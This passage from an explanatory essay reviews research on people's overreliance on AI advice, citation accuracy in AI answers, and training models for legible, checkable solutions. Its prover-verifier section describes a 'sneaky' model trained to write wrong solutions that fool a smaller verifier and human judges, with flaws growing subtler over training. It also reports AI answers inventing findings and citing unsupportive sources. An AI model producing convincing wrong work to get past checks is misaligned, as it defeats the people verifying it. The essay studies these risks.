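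On the beer reviews, people alone were right 82 per cent of the time and the AI 84 per cent. People who saw the AI's answer and confidence reached 89 per cent, higher than either alone. Those who also saw highlighting that explained the AI's answer reached 88 per cent. Explanations brought no significant improvement on the other tasks either. They generally made people more likely to accept the AI's answer whether it was right or wrong, so the gains and losses roughly cancelled out.

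The book reviews were a partial exception. When the AI misjudged a review, participants who saw highlights supporting its answer did about 5 per cent better than those who saw only its confidence. Bansal and colleagues suggest that most people could easily spot these mistakes. Participants learned after each review whether they had been right, so they may have come to discount the AI's advice.

The researchers also tried adding the best evidence against the AI's answer whenever its confidence was low. Participants then agreed with those answers less often, but their accuracy did not improve significantly. They still had to find the right answer after rejecting the AI's.

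Language models can explain their answers in fluent prose, which may be more persuasive than highlighted words. Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, asked 80 people to fact-check 20 claims each. The claims came from a collection that people had written to fool fact-checkers. ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5, read passages from Wikipedia and explained in a short paragraph whether each claim was true. It reached the right verdict on 78 per cent of the claims. Five groups of 16 people saw different material:

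| What participants saw | Accuracy when ChatGPT's explanation was right | Accuracy when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Only the claim | 61% | 49% |
| Wikipedia passages | 79% | 54% |
| ChatGPT's explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Passages and explanation | 87% | 43% |
| ChatGPT's arguments for and against | 73% | 56% |

Across all the claims, people with explanations were about as accurate as people with passages (74 against 73 per cent) and took one minute per claim instead of two and a half. But when the explanation was wrong, they did worse than people who had seen only the claim. Seeing both the explanation and the passages took 2.7 minutes per claim and did not significantly help.

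Showing people arguments for both sides removed the harm but also much of the benefit, because ChatGPT could make a convincing case for a falsehood. For example, one false claim was that Joe Torre ranks third in baseball history for wins as a manager. ChatGPT ranked him third when arguing for the claim and fifth, which is correct, when arguing against it. Someone who didn't follow baseball had little basis for choosing between the two.

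These participants' choices look more reasonable by the strategy-graded standard, because someone who always followed ChatGPT would have been right about 78 per cent of the time, slightly more often than the people who read its explanations and decided for themselves. But a person who always follows the AI never catches its mistakes. Participants who caught a wrong explanation most often did so by noticing that it contradicted itself, for example by calling a claim false and then giving details that supported it.

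### The cost of checking

*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) proposes that overreliance is a choice, though often not a conscious one. People weigh the effort of checking the AI's advice against the benefit of being right. If checking the explanation takes as much effort as doing the task, the explanation doesn't change their choice.

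Suppose a joiner has to cut eleven shelves of different lengths from 240-centimetre boards, and an AI tells him that five boards will be enough. He thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that this is wrong, in which case he would run short on site and lose £200 worth of work. Trusting the AI therefore has an expected cost of £20. Planning the cuts himself would take an hour, which he values at £30, so he trusts the AI.

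Suppose the AI then explains that it placed the longest shelves first and fitted the shorter ones into the gaps. This may accurately describe its method, but the joiner would still need an hour to find out whether five boards are enough. If the AI instead lists which shelves to cut from which board, he can add up the lengths in five minutes. That costs £2.50, so checking is now worthwhile.

In general, let $p$ be the chance that the advice is wrong, $L$ the loss from following wrong advice, $d$ the chance that a check reveals the error and $c$ the cost of the check. Checking pays if

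$$c < d\,p\,L.$$

The cutting list lowers $c$ from £30 to £2.50 and keeps $d$ close to 1. A higher $L$ would also change the joiner's mind. If running short cost him £500, the expected loss would be £50, and he would plan the cuts himself even without the list.

An explanation can also discourage checking by lowering people's estimate of $p$ without changing the real chance of an error. If the account of the method convinces the joiner that the AI is wrong only one time in a hundred, his expected loss seems to be £2, and even the five-minute check no longer looks worthwhile. Something like this may have happened in the experiments by Bansal and colleagues and by Si and colleagues.

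Vasconcelos and colleagues tested their account on 731 people, who had to find which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit, and its accuracy was usually 80 per cent. For some participants it also drew a path to that exit, which went through a wall whenever the AI was wrong.

In mazes of 10 by 10 squares, the drawn path made no difference to overreliance, as the researchers expected, because people could easily solve these mazes themselves. The researchers expected a benefit at 25 by 25 but found no clear difference. At 50 by 50, the drawn path reduced overreliance. A path that the AI described in words ("left, up, right" and so on) was harder to check and did no better than no explanation.

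In another version, the drawn path turned blue after it crossed a wall. None of the participants who saw this version accepted a wrong answer, but there were only 15 of them. Participants also accepted fewer wrong answers when they earned 50 cents for each maze they solved correctly instead of one cent.

These results fit the cost-benefit account well, but the mazes made checking unusually easy because every wrong answer came with a path that visibly broke the rules. An AI's explanation for wrong medical or financial advice may have no visible flaw, in which case $d$ is close to zero and even a quick check is a waste of time.

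The account also implies that people will check less as AI improves. If the joiner's AI were wrong only once in a thousand times, his expected loss would be 20 pence, and he would reasonably skip even the five-minute check. But if every joiner did the same, nobody would catch the remaining mistakes before they caused damage. Checking could still be worthwhile when $L$ is much larger, as in deciding whether to operate on a patient.

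### Making people think first

Some designers try to make people think about advice instead of making the advice easier to check. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested this approach, known as cognitive forcing, on 199 people in *To Trust or to Think* (2021). Participants looked at pictures of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and chose a lower-carbohydrate replacement with a similar flavour. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient in 75 per cent of the meals. Some people saw its suggestion and explanation immediately. Others had to make their own choice first, wait 30 seconds or click a button to see the suggestion.

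When the AI picked the wrong ingredient, people agreed with it 64 per cent of the time if they saw its suggestion immediately, and 48 per cent of the time if they faced one of the obstacles. The obstacles also raised the share who found the right ingredient from 8 to 27 per cent. But people with no AI found it 49 per cent of the time on the same meals, so the obstacles undid only part of the harm.

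Across all the meals, people chose the right ingredient about as often with the obstacles (57 per cent) as without them (56 per cent). The effects of the three obstacles did not differ significantly, so the experiment doesn't show that deciding first works better than waiting.

Participants also tended to give the lowest ratings to the designs that protected them best. People who enjoy hard thinking benefited most. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), on AI-assisted writing, likewise warns that too much friction can reduce performance and trust. Friction makes it less convenient to accept advice without thinking, but it doesn't make the advice easier to check.

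### Newer studies with language models

Many of the early experiments used simulated AI or models that are now old, but newer studies mostly confirm their results. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of 106 experiments that found that people working with an AI did worse on average than the better of the two alone. It also cites an analysis that found that AI assistance improved people's performance, but that predictions with explanations helped no more than predictions alone.

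In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) gave 308 people eight hard factual questions each, with answers the researchers had prepared using ChatGPT. When the answers came with explanations, participants' agreement rose from 67 to 78 per cent for right answers and from 78 to 83 per cent for wrong ones. People probably accepted wrong answers more often than right ones because the researchers had picked questions that most people get wrong.

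Links to sources, by contrast, lowered acceptance of wrong answers to 68 per cent. People also accepted fewer wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself. In one case, the AI answered yes when asked whether more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but its explanation put Brazil's population at 213 million and the continent's at 430 million. Anyone who compared the numbers could see the mistake without knowing anything else about South America.

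Based on this experiment, *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) distinguishes cues that make an answer easier to verify from cues that make it look more authoritative or complete. In the joiner's case, the cutting list makes the answer easier to verify, while the fluent account of the method only makes the AI look competent.

Mishra and colleagues found that a more detailed display can also mislead people. They asked 240 people to judge the prices of used cars with an AI that combined photographs and technical specifications. Some also saw what the AI concluded from each source separately. The researchers chose the cars so that the AI was right 75 per cent of the time whether or not its two conclusions agreed. Participants still followed it more often when they saw agreement, and seeing disagreement didn't change their decisions.

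Explanations in words made people's decisions more accurate in this experiment by leading them to follow the AI more often. They did not help people tell good advice from bad. Agreement between two sources is often a good sign in ordinary life, so relying on it was not unreasonable. But to make good use of the two conclusions, participants needed to know how they were related to the AI's accuracy.

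*Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026) gives the clearest reason to revise the older findings. In its fact-checking experiment, 208 people could open the documents behind the AI's verdict with one click. Participants used 36 per cent of the wrong verdicts when given no explanation, 39 per cent when given an explanation of the verdict and 32 per cent when given an explanation of the AI's uncertainty. These differences were not significant, so explanations need not increase overreliance when people can easily check the evidence.

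The explanations did change how people checked. Just over half of the participants given an explanation opened every document, compared with 83 per cent of those given none. Warren and colleagues also made it easy to reject advice, because participants who didn't use the AI's verdict could choose to "do more research" without having to do any. This makes their acceptance rates hard to compare with those of Kim and colleagues, whose participants had to give an answer.

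Newer models can also show their chain of thought, the text in which they work through a problem. In *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, Lim, Shin and Hong (2026) showed 50 people solutions by OpenAI's GPT-5 in six formats, with a single error planted in some of the solutions. Participants preferred solutions that began with a plan or split the problem into parts, but they were better at finding errors in plain step-by-step reasoning. With the formats they preferred, they also flagged more correct solutions as wrong, and they reported high trust and little willingness to check.

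People who tried to diagnose errors for *When the Chain Breaks* (2026) complained that long chains of thought were repetitive and badly organised, and some searched the web or relied on their own knowledge instead. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) found that people's trust in a model's reasoning depended mostly on whether they agreed with its answer, even if the reasoning was flawed. People who judge reasoning this way can't use it to check whether the answer is right.

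Models have improved since GPT-5 appeared in August 2025. Better models probably contradict themselves less often, which is generally good for users but removes a clue that has helped people notice wrong answers.

### Can an untrue explanation help?

Fok and Weld argue that an unfaithful explanation is good enough for a single decision if people can use it to check the answer. They compare it to the argument people often construct after solving a problem by intuition, which others can check even if it doesn't describe how the solution was found. A complete list of the weights in a large statistical model is faithful but practically useless to someone who has to decide.

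The maze experiments support this argument. The researchers generated both the simulated AI's answers and its paths, so the AI had no reasoning of its own to report, but the paths still helped people solve large mazes.

The best reply is that people rarely use an AI only once. Fok and Weld concede that faithful explanations may teach people over time what a system can do. Suppose the system that highlighted a mark outside the lung was right, and a biopsy confirms the cancer. The explanation did not help the doctor with this diagnosis, but if it is faithful, she has learned that the system responds to the mark. If the mark comes from a particular scanner, she can be more careful with other scans from that machine. An unfaithful explanation that highlighted the tumour would have looked better but hidden the system's reliance on the mark.

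It is uncertain whether people learn this way. The experiments by Bansal, Buçinca, Kim, Warren and their colleagues lasted about 13 to 30 minutes, which left participants little time to get to know a system. The participants who judged book reviews may have learned when to discount the AI, but they got feedback after every answer and could have learned from that alone. So faithful explanations may add little where feedback is quick and reliable.

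Faithful explanations should matter more where feedback is slow or never comes, as with a ten-year forecast. But testing their faithfulness requires experiments on the system, which a developer or auditor can run much more easily than a doctor with a patient waiting. Fok and Weld likewise expect explanations of a system's reasoning to be more useful for finding faults in the system than for deciding whether to accept a particular piece of advice.

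## Answers with citations: checking advice against its sources

The most common attempt to make AI advice checkable is to cite sources. Google shows an AI Overview above many search results, which is a short answer by its Gemini model with links to web pages. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Perplexity also add links to their answers. A reader who doubts a statement can open the linked page and compare the two. She doesn't need to know how the model works, and she needs far less knowledge of the subject than she would to judge the answer unaided. But citations only help if the pages support the answer and she opens them.

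### Citation recall and precision

Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023), in *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*, defined two measures of how well citations support an answer. Citation recall is the share of statements that their citations fully support. Citation precision is the share of citations that support their statement. Suppose an AI answers a question about storing honey in four sentences:

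| Sentence | Cited pages | What is on the pages |
|---|---|---|
| Honey keeps for years in a sealed jar. | A | The same statement |
| It may crystallise, but gentle warming makes it liquid again. | B, C | B: honey can crystallise. C: gentle warming makes it liquid |
| Babies under one should not eat it. | D | Honey recipes, with nothing about babies |
| Dark honey keeps longer than light honey. | None | – |

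The citations fully support the first two of the four sentences, so recall is 50 per cent. Pages B and C each cover only half of the second sentence, but both count towards precision because together they cover all of it. Three of the four citations therefore support their sentence, and precision is 75 per cent.

An answer needs both high recall and high precision. An answer that cited every page on the web for every sentence would have high recall but precision close to zero, while one with ten sentences and a single good citation would have 100 per cent precision but 10 per cent recall.

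Neither score measures whether a statement is true. Honey can give babies botulism, so the warning about babies is correct and important, but it lowers both scores. Liu and colleagues accept this because they want to know whether readers can check a statement, and deciding whether it is true is much harder.

They put 1,450 questions to each of four AI search engines, ranging from old Google searches to essay questions from an Oxford entrance exam. Thirty-four annotators checked the answers against the cited pages. Recall averaged 51.5 per cent and precision 74.5 per cent, about the same as for the honey answer. Recall ranged from 11 per cent for YouChat to 69 per cent for perplexity.ai.

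The annotators still rated the answers 4.5 out of 5 for helpfulness on average. Bing Chat had the highest precision and the lowest helpfulness rating, apparently because it often copied text from the cited pages whether or not it fitted the question. Asked whether cooperation or competition drives the evolution of society, it copied passages about biological evolution. Four engines are too few to establish a general trade-off between precision and helpfulness, but an answer can have good citations and be of little use.

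### Later audits

Paying people to open every page is slow, so SourceCheckup, which Wu, Wu and colleagues (2025) present in *An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References*, automates the work for medical answers. It generates questions like those on medical forums, splits each model's answer into single statements and uses a language model to compare each one with the cited sources. An early version covered five leading models, 1,200 questions and more than 40,000 pairs of statements and sources, according to the AI institute Stanford HAI. Most of the models struggled to produce relevant sources. The checking model agreed with the doctors' consensus more often than the doctors agreed with one another. *When fluency outpaces provenance* sums up the SourceCheckup tests as showing that valid links did not guarantee a fully supported answer, even from models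 that retrieve documents before they write.

Four audits from 2026 cover newer systems. *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models as research agents, which search the web repeatedly and then write a report. *OpenBioRQ* (2026) examined 4,649 citations of real papers and trials in answers to biomedical research questions. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026) sent Google 55,393 trending searches in March and April and split the resulting overviews into 98,020 claims. *Does the Citation Matter?* (Agnoli, Barna and colleagues, 2026) did something similar in September with 3,611 health questions.

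| Audit | What it checked | Share with support |
|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Citations from four AI search engines, 2023 | 75% |
| Onweller and colleagues | Citations in reports by the leading companies' models | 39–77%, depending on the model |
| *OpenBioRQ* | Citations in biomedical answers | 37% fully, 47% partly |
| *Measuring Google AI Overviews* | Claims in AI Overviews, trending searches | All but 11% |
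| Agnoli and colleagues | Cited statements in AI Overviews, health questions | 57% |

These numbers are less certain than they look. The last two audits examined the same Google product and got very different results, probably because the health questions were harder and the checking programs differed. The program that Agnoli and colleagues used found support for only 47 per cent of the cited statements. After rechecking 100 statements by hand, they concluded that the program was too strict and estimated the true share at 57 per cent, plus or minus about 12 points. Onweller and colleagues treated a citation at the end of a passage as covering every uncited sentence before it, so they may have marked some citations as failures for not supporting claims they were never meant to support.

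Automated audits can also be badly wrong. The first version of *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (2026) reported that 17 per cent of the citations in 50 survey papers about language models could not be traced to any source. After a reader asked about the figure, the researchers checked each of these "phantoms", found that errors in their own program had produced the result, and withdrew it.

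More searching doesn't necessarily make citations more accurate. When Onweller and colleagues raised the limit on an agent's searches and other tool uses from 2 to 150, the share of citations that passed the fact check fell from 79 to 17 per cent for GPT-5.4 and from 80 to 58 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6. Nearly all the links still worked and led to pages on the right topic, so a reader who only glanced at them would have missed the errors.

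Answers can also become more accurate while their citations get worse. The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds* reports an analysis of 4,326 searches by the start-up Oumi. After Google moved from Gemini 2 to Gemini 3, the share of answers that were correct rose from 85 to 91 per cent. But among the correct answers, the share whose links did not fully support them rose from 37 to 56 per cent. Google replied that the study had "serious holes".

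Agnoli and colleagues likewise found no relation between how well the sources supported an overview and how well it met standards that doctors had written for each question. Overviews without sources scored as well as the others. This may be because Gemini answers from what it learned in training and then looks for pages that match. The citations would then be unfaithful, though still useful for checking the answer if the pages supported it.

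### Three ways a citation can fail

The simplest failure is a source that doesn't exist. In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) tested more than 50,000 web addresses cited by ten models and agents. Depending on the model, between 3 and 13 per cent were dead and had no record in the Wayback Machine, a large archive of old web pages, so they had probably never existed. This failure is easy to fix. Rao and colleagues wrote an 83-line program that tests links, and when three models could use it while answering, the share of dead links fell below 1 per cent.

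A link checker can't detect when a real source fails to support a claim, so someone has to read the source. In *AI Invented a Finding in My Own Research Paper* (Illingworth, 2026), an academic describes asking Claude to summarise a paper he had written. According to the summary, the paper proved that poetry boosts memory by 27 per cent. The paper actually analysed poems by community groups about environmental change and had nothing to do with memory. In one of the health overviews, Google told a parent whose child had bumped their head to keep the child awake, though none of the cited pages advised this.

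The third failure is a source that supports the claim but is itself wrong. Parenting guides from the 1970s often advised putting babies to sleep on their front, which doctors now warn against because it raises the risk of cot death. An AI that repeated the advice and cited such a guide would have perfect recall and precision. To catch the error, a parent would have to know that the guide was out of date or compare it with other sources. The AI's accuracy in reporting a source is also little evidence that the source is right, since *Measuring Google AI Overviews* found that source quality and the accuracy of the overviews' reporting were largely independent.

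AI may be making this third failure more common. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) examined the pages that ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity cited in answer to 712 questions. A detector classed about 16 per cent of them as AI-generated, according to *User First Intelligence* (2026). Such detectors make mistakes, and a page written by AI may be accurate. But if an AI invented the claim on the cited page, an answer that cites the page is just repeating the invention.

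Scientific papers also contain fabricated references. Eye on Optics' *Fake citations abound in medical literature* (2026) reports that an audit in *The Lancet* found 4,046 of them in 2.5 million biomedical papers. That is only about one reference in 24,000, but the rate had grown more than twelvefold since 2023.

Even with perfect citations, people can check only part of most advice. Suppose an AI accurately reports two studies of an operation, one that favours it and one that doesn't, and then recommends the operation. The patient can check what the AI said about each study, but the recommendation also depends on how the AI weighed them. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that citations let people verify what the sources contain but not how the AI reasons from them.

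### Do people open the sources?

People hardly ever click on the sources cited in AI answers, at least in ordinary searches. In *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026) recorded the web browsing of 900 American adults during March 2025. People clicked on a source cited in an AI Overview in about 1 per cent of their visits to pages with one. They also clicked on ordinary search results about half as often when an overview appeared (8 per cent of visits against 15).

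This understates checking somewhat, because the researchers counted only the first three cited links and only the next page a person opened. Many searches also don't need a check, because a wrong answer would do little harm, as when someone looks up a film's release date.

In *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, Ouyang and Narechania (2026) asked 12 students to judge whether answers from nine chatbots were accurate, which gave them a reason to check the references. The students clicked on references most often with ChatGPT, but only about 12 per cent of the time. They were still mostly satisfied with the answers. The group was tiny, but its behaviour fits the browsing data.

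People can behave quite differently when checking is easy and clearly the task. Most participants in the fact-checking experiment by Warren and colleagues opened every document. But a web page is usually longer than a prepared document, and the relevant sentence can be anywhere on it. The annotators in the 2023 audit needed about four minutes to rate an answer and check its citations. At that rate, someone who asks an AI fifteen questions in a day would spend about an hour checking the answers.

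Some people check only where an answer's sources come from. In interviews for *Exploring the Role of Large Language Models in Primary Care*, family doctors in the United States and the Netherlands said that they looked at how reliable the cited sources were, and that this gave them a sense of security. This is a sensible precaution against bad sources, but a doctor who sees a respected journal in the list and stops there hasn't checked whether the article supports the answer.

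### Does checking teach people to trust?

Universities and employers often tell people to use AI but always verify its output. Michael Rowe, who writes about AI in education, argues in *"Always verify AI" trains students to trust it more, not less* that this advice is self-defeating. Its unstated purpose, in his view, is to make students sceptical by having them catch mistakes. That worked while models made frequent, crude mistakes. As models improve, the remaining mistakes are rare, fluent and mostly in areas where students can't judge the answer. A student who keeps checking finds nothing, trusts the model a little more each time, and gradually loses the habit of checking because it brings no reward.

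Rowe offers no experiment, but a made-up example shows how this could happen. Suppose a model gets 20 per cent of its answers wrong and a student catches three quarters of the errors. She sees an error rate of 15 per cent, which is close to the truth. A better model gets only 2 per cent wrong, but its errors are so plausible that she catches a tenth of them. She sees an error rate of 0.2 per cent and thinks the model is ten times as reliable as it is.

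Still, she is right to trust the second model more, because she misses fewer than two errors in every hundred of its answers, compared with five from the first. Her only mistake is how far she trusts it, which matters when an error would have serious consequences.

Citations also weaken Rowe's argument, because a student can catch an unsupported statement without knowing the subject. Anyone who opened Illingworth's paper could have seen that it contained no figure of 27 per cent. Such failures are not yet rare. If about four in ten cited statements about health lack support, a student who checks ten will probably find several. Checking would be worthwhile, though it would mainly teach her to distrust the citations. The answers themselves may be right much more often than their citations support them.

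Teachers can also plant errors, much as airport scanners sometimes show security staff fake images of weapons in luggage so that people who almost never see a real weapon still get practice and feedback. Rowe's own remedy is similar. He would teach students to recognise which claims they can check independently, and give them checks whose feedback rewards the effort.

### Cheap answers, costly checks

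Even people who know how to check may have good reasons not to. In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) model an economy in which the cost of producing work with AI keeps falling while the cost of verifying it still depends on human time. The gap between what AI can produce and what people can afford to check widens until using unverified output becomes "privately rational", since whoever skips the check keeps the savings while others bear much of the risk.

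Suppose a consultancy sells AI-written reports for £600 each. Generating one costs almost nothing, but checking its 60 citations at five minutes each takes five hours, or £200 in wages. One report in ten contains an error that costs the client £5,000, and the firm then refunds its fee. The firm skips the check because it would cost £200 and save only £60 in expected refunds. Yet a check that caught these errors would prevent an expected loss of £500 per report.

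The firm's incentive to check reports depends on who pays for mistakes. If the firm had to cover the client's whole loss, it would check every report to avoid an expected cost of £500. Catalini and colleagues therefore recommend liability rules that make firms bear such losses. These rules would be less help to someone who gets bad advice from a free chatbot, because she may never find out that the advice was wrong, let alone prove how much she lost as a result.

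The cost of checking can also change. If the report showed the relevant source passage beside each claim, a reader might need 30 seconds per citation instead of five minutes. Checking would then cost £20, and the firm would do it even if it stood to lose only its fee. Computers already check cheaply whether links work, and programs such as SourceCheckup can compare more claims with their sources than people could.

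Catalini and colleagues warn that using AI to verify AI creates false confidence, because the two systems may share blind spots. This objection is serious when one model judges whether another's advice is good, but weaker when the checking model only compares a sentence with a passage, since a person can repeat a sample of the comparisons, as Agnoli and colleagues did. Their program agreed with people on 81 of 100 statements, so it is reliable enough to flag suspicious citations but not to replace a reader when much depends on the answer.

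In *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs*, Ma (2026) doubts that better AI will solve the problem in science. The work of writing a plausible paper used to keep out many bad ones. AI has removed that filter, and people who want to pad their publication lists can keep using unreliable models however good the best ones become. Each paper also needs its own check, and every reader who wants to verify it has to reconstruct the argument from the prose.

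Ma therefore proposes that authors publish a "blueprint" with each paper, a diagram that links every claim to its evidence and assumptions. The author would make the diagram once, and readers could then check a single link without working through the whole paper. This could save a lot of time in total for a paper with thousands of readers. It would save less for a chatbot's answer, which usually has only one reader, so the AI would have to lay out the support itself with little extra work.

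## What it costs to make a model's answers checkable

Developers can make an AI's answers easier to check by training the model to write solutions that a weaker reader can follow, or by accepting an answer only if it comes with something a computer can test, such as a program. Both requirements can reduce accuracy, because a model may reach a correct answer that it can't support in the required form.

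Two experiments measured how much accuracy models lose when their answers must be checkable. An OpenAI model trained to write checkable solutions solved about 60 per cent of a set of school maths problems, compared with about 80 per cent when trained only for correct answers. A Google model solved 93 of 120 visual puzzles when it could give the answer directly, and 68 when it had to submit a program.

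### Right answers that people can't follow

Developers often improve a model's mathematics with reinforcement learning. The model writes many solutions, a program compares each final answer with the known one, and training makes the successful kinds of solution more likely. The reward depends only on the final answer, so it gives the model no incentive to keep the rest of the solution readable.

In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a model from OpenAI's GPT-4 family this way on grade-school word problems. Its accuracy rose, but it began to solve each problem in several ways within one solution. Later in training, its solutions became largely unintelligible, though they still ended in the right answer.

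OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024) reports an experiment in which people had 45 seconds to judge whether a model's solution was correct. They judged solutions from the start of training reliably, but were slower with later ones and made nearly twice as many errors. Training for correctness had reduced the solutions' legibility, or how easily a reader with limited time or ability can tell whether they are right. Legibility fell most on problems the model could not reliably solve, where a check would have been most useful.

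### Training against a small verifier

To keep the solutions legible, Kirchner and colleagues trained the model, the prover, together with a much smaller model, the verifier. The verifier had taken about a thousandth as much computing power to train as the prover. Each round of their method has three steps:

1. The researchers train the verifier to give correct solutions higher scores than wrong ones. They know the right answers, so they can label every solution it learns from.
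2. They train the prover on other problems, in two roles set by the prompt. In the "helpful" role, it earns most for correct solutions that the verifier scores highly. In the "sneaky" role, it earns most for wrong solutions that the verifier scores highly.
3. They add the new solutions to the verifier's training data, reset both models to their original weights and start the next round.

A wrong solution that fools the verifier in one round becomes a labelled example in the next. The sneaky prover then has to find a new way to fool the verifier, which took longer and longer over the rounds.

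The rewards can be written compactly. Let $v$ be the verifier's score, between 0 and 1. Let $q = 1$ if the solution fits the prover's role (correct for helpful, wrong for sneaky) and $q = 0$ if it doesn't. The reward $r(v, q)$ should meet two conditions:

$$r(v_1, 1) > r(v_2, 0) \quad \text{for all } v_1 \text{ and } v_2,$$

$$r(v_1, 1) > r(v_2, 1) \quad \text{whenever } v_1 > v_2.$$

A solution that fits the role must always earn more than one that doesn't, and among solutions that fit, more convincing ones must earn more. For example, the reward could be $1 + v$ for solutions that fit, where $v$ is the score for how convincing the solution is, and 0 for the rest. In the helpful role, a correct solution with a score of 0.3 would then earn 1.3, and a wrong one with a score of 0.9 would earn nothing. The same wrong solution would earn 1.9 in the sneaky role.

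Kirchner and colleagues prove that an idealised version of this game is in equilibrium exactly when the check is complete and sound. This guarantee does not extend to real language models, and the reward that worked best in practice broke the first condition. It gave −1 to every solution with a below-average score, even if it fitted the role, so a correct but unconvincing solution could earn less than a wrong one that scored slightly above average.

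A reward that met both conditions worked less well. The researchers suspect that the helpful and sneaky solutions soon differed in style, so the verifier could tell them apart without learning to detect mistakes.

One of OpenAI's examples shows how the sneaky prover's mistakes changed with training. Aliya is 3, Shawna is three times as old as Aliya, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna, so he is 45. After one round of training, the prover correctly found that Shawna is 9 but then wrote that 5 × 9 = 36. After three rounds, it wrote that Shawna is 3 × 5 = 15 and her father 5 × 15 = 75. Both multiplications are right, so a reader who checks only the arithmetic will accept the answer. The reader has to go back to the question to see that the first 5 should be a 3.

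The method also depended on the verifier's size. It worked when the verifier had between a thousandth and about a sixtieth of the prover's computing power, but training became unstable when it had only a ten-thousandth. One prover, asked for the age of Shawna's father, wrote at length about defining useful concepts and concluded that he had paid 385 dollars.

When the verifier was as large as the prover, it did not become harder to fool, and the prover's solutions were accurate but hard to follow. Kirchner and colleagues suggest that a prover can more easily exploit the mistakes of a verifier similar to itself, though they could not rule out badly chosen training settings as the cause.

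### The legibility tax

Kirchner and colleagues tested whether solutions that convince a small model also make sense to people. They collected 15,983 judgements from 75 people, who again had 45 seconds per solution and no calculator or scratch paper. As training went on, people judged the helpful prover's solutions faster and more accurately. By the end of training, these solutions were as legible as those the model had written before it, and more of them were correct.

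The wrong solutions in this test were the helpful prover's mistakes. The evidence about deliberately misleading solutions comes from a pilot with only ten people. They judged these solutions less accurately in later rounds, perhaps because the flaws had become subtler. But they saw the rounds in order over a month, so they may have been tired. The experiment is therefore good evidence that people can better judge a model rewarded for being right, but only weak evidence about a model rewarded for fooling them.

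This method made the OpenAI model's answers more legible but less accurate than training for correctness alone did. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, put the model's accuracy at 60 per cent with this method and 80 per cent with training for correctness alone. Kirchner and colleagues call such a loss a legibility tax. According to OpenAI, the method kept half of the improvement from training for correctness, which implies that the model started at about 40 per cent.

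Whether it is worth making a model's answers checkable depends on how much a wrong answer costs and how many wrong answers people catch. Suppose a flooring company uses a model to calculate the materials for each job. A wrong quantity costs the company £1,000, and a surveyor would charge £250 to do the calculation properly. If the model is right 80 per cent of the time but nobody can follow its solutions, its mistakes cost an average of £200 per job.

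Suppose a second model is right only 60 per cent of the time but writes legible solutions. An employee spends £10 worth of time reading each one and sends the wrong ones to the surveyor. If she catches every mistake and never rejects a correct solution, the average cost is

$$£10 + 0.4 \times £250 = £110.$$

She can miss up to 30 per cent of the mistakes before the legible model costs more. But if a wrong quantity cost only £300, the more accurate model's mistakes would cost £60 per job, and the company should use that model without checking.

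The method also needs training problems with known answers, and questions such as whether a town should build a school have none. Kirchner and colleagues hope that a model trained on many kinds of problem with known answers would also write legibly about questions without known answers, but they trained theirs on only one kind of problem. Some judgements are also hard to put into words. People easily recognise a face, for example, but can hardly explain how.

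### Solving first and writing up afterwards

Mathematicians often find an answer on scratch paper and write a readable proof later. The OpenAI prover had to do both in the same text. Kirchner and colleagues suggested that a second model could write the readable version.

Kim and Lee trained one model, the solver, for correctness alone and then left it unchanged. A second model, the translator, received each problem with the solver's solution and rewrote the solution for a small verifier. In one role, the translator had to argue convincingly for the solver's answer. In the other, it received the correct answer and had to argue convincingly for a different one. Kim and Lee call the first role "faithful", but they mean only that the final answer matches the solver's.

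They tested the models on 1,024 grade-school maths problems:

| Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Before training | 9.6% |
| Solver trained for correctness | 57.0% |
| Solver with translator | 56.9% |
| Older method, with one model doing both jobs | 22.3% |

The tax seems to disappear because the translator's prompt contains the solver's final answer and an instruction to end with it. The translator did so 99.8 per cent of the time, so the system was bound to be about as accurate as the solver. Kim and Lee did not test on people whether the translator makes solutions easier to check, which is the important question.

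One of their examples raises doubts. A library lends 42 books one day and three times as many the next, and the question asks for the total. After eight rounds of training, the translator writes that the library lent 42 books on the first day and 3 × 42 = 126 on the second, then gives the answer as 168 without showing the addition. In the sneaky role, it writes the same two steps and answers 126. The steps don't show which answer is right, so a reader has to notice that the question asks for a total and do the addition herself. That is easy here, but in a long argument the missing step might be the hardest one.

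The older method's low score is also weak evidence about that method. Kim and Lee changed several details when they reran it, including the training algorithm, and stopped after four rounds. Their prover was a 2023 version of Llama 2 with seven billion weights, and their verifier had 1.5 billion, both tiny by current standards. The prover also could not reason before writing its proof, which Kim and Lee say may have caused much of the loss.

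Using a translator creates a different risk, because its job is to write up the solver's answer clearly even when that answer is wrong. Kim and Lee could penalise convincing versions of wrong answers in training because they knew the right ones. But when people use the system on new problems, nobody can tell the translator which of the solver's answers are wrong.

### A program instead of an answer

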